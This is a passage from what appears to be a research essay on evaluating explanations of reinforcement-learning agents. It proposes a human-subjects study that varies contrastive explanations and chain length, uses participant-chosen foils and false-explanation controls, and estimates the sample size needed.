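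*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) urges researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, and to use their opinions as a supplement. Task prediction is one such measure. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) uses it, with a penalty for wrong answers, to test explanations of what a player is trying to do in the puzzle game Sokoban. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead tests whether 70 people can recognize what caused an agent's failures, and measures satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately.

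### A direct test of contrast and minimal completeness

A direct test would vary the contrast and the chain length independently, with every participant asking the same kind of question, "why not b?". Half the participants would read a separate account of each action, and the other half would read only the differences between those two accounts. Within each half, some would get the whole chain and others a minimally complete version. The task would need longer chains than those in the depots-and-barracks game. Yu and colleagues' marine-building task would work, since shortening its chain removes the barracks.

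Before they see an explanation, participants should state which action they expected, and the program should use that action as the foil. An extra group with random foils would show how much the right foil matters. Participants should all see the same diagram or none at all.

The researchers would also have to check the explanations against the agent's own policy before showing them to anyone. They could then include a few plausible but false ones. If people rate the false explanations as highly as the true ones, the ratings measure only how convincing an explanation sounds.

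The predictions should include states where the agent would choose b. Someone who understands why the agent built a depot rather than barracks should be able to recognize when it will build barracks, while someone who has only noticed that it builds many depots will get these cases wrong. Participants should also say what b would have led to, and the researchers would score those answers separately.

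Such a study would need more people than the earlier ones. The intervals in the 120-person study imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If contrast raises scores by one point, or half a correct prediction out of eight, researchers would need about 120 people with contrast and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They could use the same 240 people to test the effect of chain length. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on eight questions, so longer tests would require fewer people. With 16 questions each, about half as many would be enough.
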